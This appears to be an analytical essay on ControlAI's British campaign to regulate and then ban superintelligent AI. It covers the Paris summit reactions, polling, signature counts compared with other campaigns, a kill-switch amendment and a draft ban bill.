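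The refusal split people who wanted stricter rules. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), a press release from the British fact-checking charity, described it as damaging to Britain's standing. Some safety advocates were delighted because they thought a statement that ignored weapons and loss of control deserved to fail. Connor Axiotes, another advocate whom Mowshowitz quoted, was unsure how happy to be, since neither country seemed to have refused to sign as a stand for safety.

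### ControlAI and the other critics

ControlAI's view of the refusal is unknown, as no known statement by the group addresses it or the final text. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reused Miotti's "wholly devoid" line after the meeting without naming him, but he had said it about the draft. Britain's complaint about national security overlapped with his about global security. ControlAI could have welcomed the decision on those grounds, or worried that Britain was following an American administration with no interest in safety.

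Critics commonly complained that the summit had missed an opportunity, though they did not all mean the same one. Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity", and Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report, said that the summit had missed the chance to take major risks seriously.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, took the position closest to Miotti's. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* quotes him describing ambiguous pledges as "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". His institute also urged countries not to sign, a more direct intervention in the summit than any ControlAI is known to have made. Miotti was more explicit about the cause of the danger, naming superintelligence and blaming the company leaders trying to build it.

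Amodei, one of those leaders, wrote in his statement for Anthropic that AI might be comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead, security risks (including those from autonomous AI) and the coming economic upheaval. He welcomed the companies' safety plans, but thought governments should enforce transparency about them and help measure dangerous abilities, including through outside evaluators.

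Amodei and Miotti agreed that time was short and that voluntary promises needed some legal backing. But Amodei wanted democracies to build powerful AI first, while ControlAI wanted governments to stop anyone from building it. Transparency rules would help the public see how Anthropic was managing the risk but leave the company free to keep building. ControlAI was asking for more in Britain, where it had just published a poll and a statement by lawmakers calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

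## The British campaign launched before Paris, and what it became

On 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit, ControlAI released an opinion poll and a statement signed by 16 British lawmakers. The campaign targeted the British government. Labour had promised AI legislation before winning the 2024 election but kept delaying its bill, and in January the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, had announced that AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation to raise growth. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Miotti accused the government of sidelining its promises "for the shiny attraction of growth".

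### The January 2025 poll

YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online on 16 and 17 January. Perrigo reports that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI. Only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* also reports 82% support for mandatory testing of advanced models, 76% for monitoring large computing clusters, 71% for a licensing regime and 63% for banning AI that can improve itself. A ban on smarter-than-human AI, the measure closest to ControlAI's main goal, had the least support of those reported.

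YouGov weighted the sample to represent British adults, so the questions are a bigger concern than the sample. ControlAI published the percentages without the wording. It says respondents preferred a government framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to "the current unregulated approach". If the questions used similar language, they strongly favoured one option. Hardly anyone opposes proof of safety in the abstract, and the published results do not show whether respondents knew that experts could not yet provide it, as Miotti had admitted in 2023.

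Perrigo saw growing public anxiety in the results, but ControlAI's own polls suggest that opinion had barely changed. On the most similar questions, support for preventing superhuman AI outright stayed at 60% between October 2023 and January 2025, and support for preventing its rapid arrival fell from 74% to 73%.

An independent survey of 3,513 UK residents partly supports this account. It was conducted by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Over 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee safety. The share who said laws would make them more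 comfortable with AI had risen from 62% to 72% in about two years.

ControlAI was probably right that most people in Britain wanted the state to have more power over AI. But the harms respondents to the independent survey had encountered most often were false information, financial fraud and deepfakes, and their common worries included mistakes and overreliance. None of the survey's published findings concern superintelligence, so they can't confirm the 60% support for a ban. They also suggest that many people want regulation for reasons other than ControlAI's.

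### The statement and the case for "surgical" rules

The current version of the lawmakers' statement is four sentences long. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It credits specialised AI with boosting growth and public services, but says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The signatories want the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

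The text was fairly easy to sign. Labour members could sign it as a request that their own party honour a pledge. The sentence on extinction reports what other people have said, so signatories did not have to think extinction likely. The text also did not commit them to a ban.

Miotti told Perrigo that Britain could avoid sweeping laws like the EU's AI Act, which many in the industry blame for holding back European technology. He wanted "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" that applied only to the most powerful models. For the great majority of companies, which do not train such models, this is a good answer to the charge that regulation would hurt growth. But the few that do would face strict rules. Miotti said in the same interview that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe", which amounts to a ban for now.

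### From summit texts to private briefings

ControlAI had been trying to persuade British lawmakers for some months before it went public, and it dates its systematic briefings to November 2024. In March 2025 it set out the method as the Direct Institutional Plan. The group first drafts policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then informs everyone involved in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and asks each to take a public position. In Britain this mostly meant writing to parliamentarians without an introduction, meeting them to explain the extinction risk, and asking them to sign the statement. ControlAI could then ask supporters to speak out or act in Parliament.

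Miotti gave the reasoning in a summary of the group's results, posted under the name Andrea (2026). He argued that most decision-makers had never heard of the extinction risk, and that countries would not accept the burden of preventing superintelligence without real conviction. The method's results are also easier to verify than those of campaigning around a summit, because anyone can check whether an MP has signed, while ControlAI could never show that it had changed the Bletchley Declaration.

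The number of signatories grew quickly and passed 100 in December 2025, as Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 there were 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) put the total at more than 125 in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* Miotti's figure of more than 130 may include signatories from other countries.

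ControlAI also credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems shut down in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it could put the first definition of superintelligence into law: AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The Commons had not considered the amendment by May. Even if it passed, companies would remain free to develop superintelligence until an emergency arose.

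### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and a co-author posted the most detailed evaluation of this work on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and judged it at or near the top for speed. About three full-time staff had gathered 125 signatures in sixteen months, and nearly half of the previously uncommitted politicians they met later signed.

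Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded. The evaluators also gave ControlAI a chance to comment on their draft. They disclosed this and invited criticism. Their data on ControlAI came from ControlAI.

The comparison looks less favourable when limited to members of the House of Commons. The rates below are calculated from the evaluation's figures. Zero Hour campaigns for a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and the Big Ask was Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law.

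| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ControlAI** | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| **Zero Hour** | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| **People's Pledge** | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| **The Big Ask** | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour and far more slowly than the People's Pledge. Its advantage over Zero Hour comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Members of the devolved legislatures also appear to inflate the claim that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians, against the 6.8% of councillors who signed a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge. The 8.9% appears to be all 125 names divided by the membership of Westminster alone. The 93 who sit at Westminster are about 6.6% of its members.

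There are good reasons to judge ControlAI less harshly than these numbers alone would suggest. As lgonza pointed out, the People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as its chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask had a staff of well over 100 behind it and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. Superintelligence was also a much stranger subject than Europe or the climate. But the claim that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts is hard to accept, since 64 British legislators had backed its deepfakes campaign earlier in 2024. One of them, John McDonnell, later signed the new statement. The staff who did the briefings may well have had no contacts of their own, though.

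The evaluators recommended ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They measured signatures, and acknowledged that it was still unclear whether these would lead to policy. The Big Ask won the law it campaigned for, the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum. ControlAI had no comparable success by the time of the evaluation.

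ControlAI was also talking mainly to people without executive power. The evaluators counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They warned that the comparison was unfair because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. It has, however, briefed the Prime Minister's office.

### From regulation to prohibition

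ControlAI wanted to stop superintelligence well before it asked British lawmakers to sign a statement saying so. Miotti had proposed a treaty in 2023, and in October 2024 he published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing the development of superintelligence. "Binding regulation" was an easier first request. The group's Canadian campaign is more direct, and parliamentarians who sign its statement ask their government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI.

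In Britain, ControlAI moved to an explicit ban with its own bill. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement". Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and oblige the government to seek a global ban.

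The bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around human authorities. This definition matches what ControlAI fears, but a developer might not know that a system met it until after building it. The bill's effectiveness would therefore depend largely on its other powers, to monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence. The cap on computing power that Miotti wanted in 2023 was cruder and would have applied to harmless models too, but a company could have known in advance whether it was breaking the rule.

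Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This is impressive support for a proposal few politicians would have recognised two years earlier. The group is smaller than the 93 at Westminster who had backed regulation by May, though ControlAI may have had less time to collect the names.

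Some supporters also want other things. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords prominent in the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". She also complained that Britain was being left behind in AI development. Her position is compatible with a ban on superintelligence but differs considerably from Miotti's. Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called in the same month for a broad AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), proposals that would go well beyond narrow rules for a few companies.

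*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to back the ban but said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The technology lawyer John Buyers says in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train models on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other people's work without permission generally risk a civil lawsuit.

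Narayan's point about infrastructure is stronger, but it supports both sides. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a British ban would prevent very little, but Britain would also lose very little by adopting one. The ban's main value would be diplomatic, which is how ControlAI presents it.

Neither Britain nor any other country had a law on superintelligence in early October 2026. The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one did not have the government's support.

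### The India summit and the G20

ControlAI made no known statement in response to the fourth AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reported that the hosts concentrated on inclusive growth and "demonstrable impact". Before the summit opened, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted few concrete results. Miotti's summary of ControlAI's work and plans, written the month after the summit, covered lawmakers, national bans and international agreements but did not mention the summits. He may have expected nothing from New Delhi, or the group may have had better uses for its small staff.

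ControlAI still seeks action through meetings of governments, however. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and the September letter to Burnham asked him to use the position to pursue an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". Burnham has promised to put AI "centre stage" during the presidency and to follow it with a "new global code", but he has not promised a prohibition.

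The agreement ControlAI has in mind would borrow from nuclear non-proliferation treaties, with inspections and possibly sanctions. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". He has left open whether the ban should be permanent. Asked what would follow it, he wrote that a global ban would have to come first, and that ControlAI was still unsure whether people should later try to develop superintelligence safely.

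A coalition could start without the United States and China, but it could not stop superintelligence unless it eventually persuaded or compelled both. The G20 includes both countries, but its joint statements depend on consensus, and in Paris the United States had refused to sign a far less demanding text.
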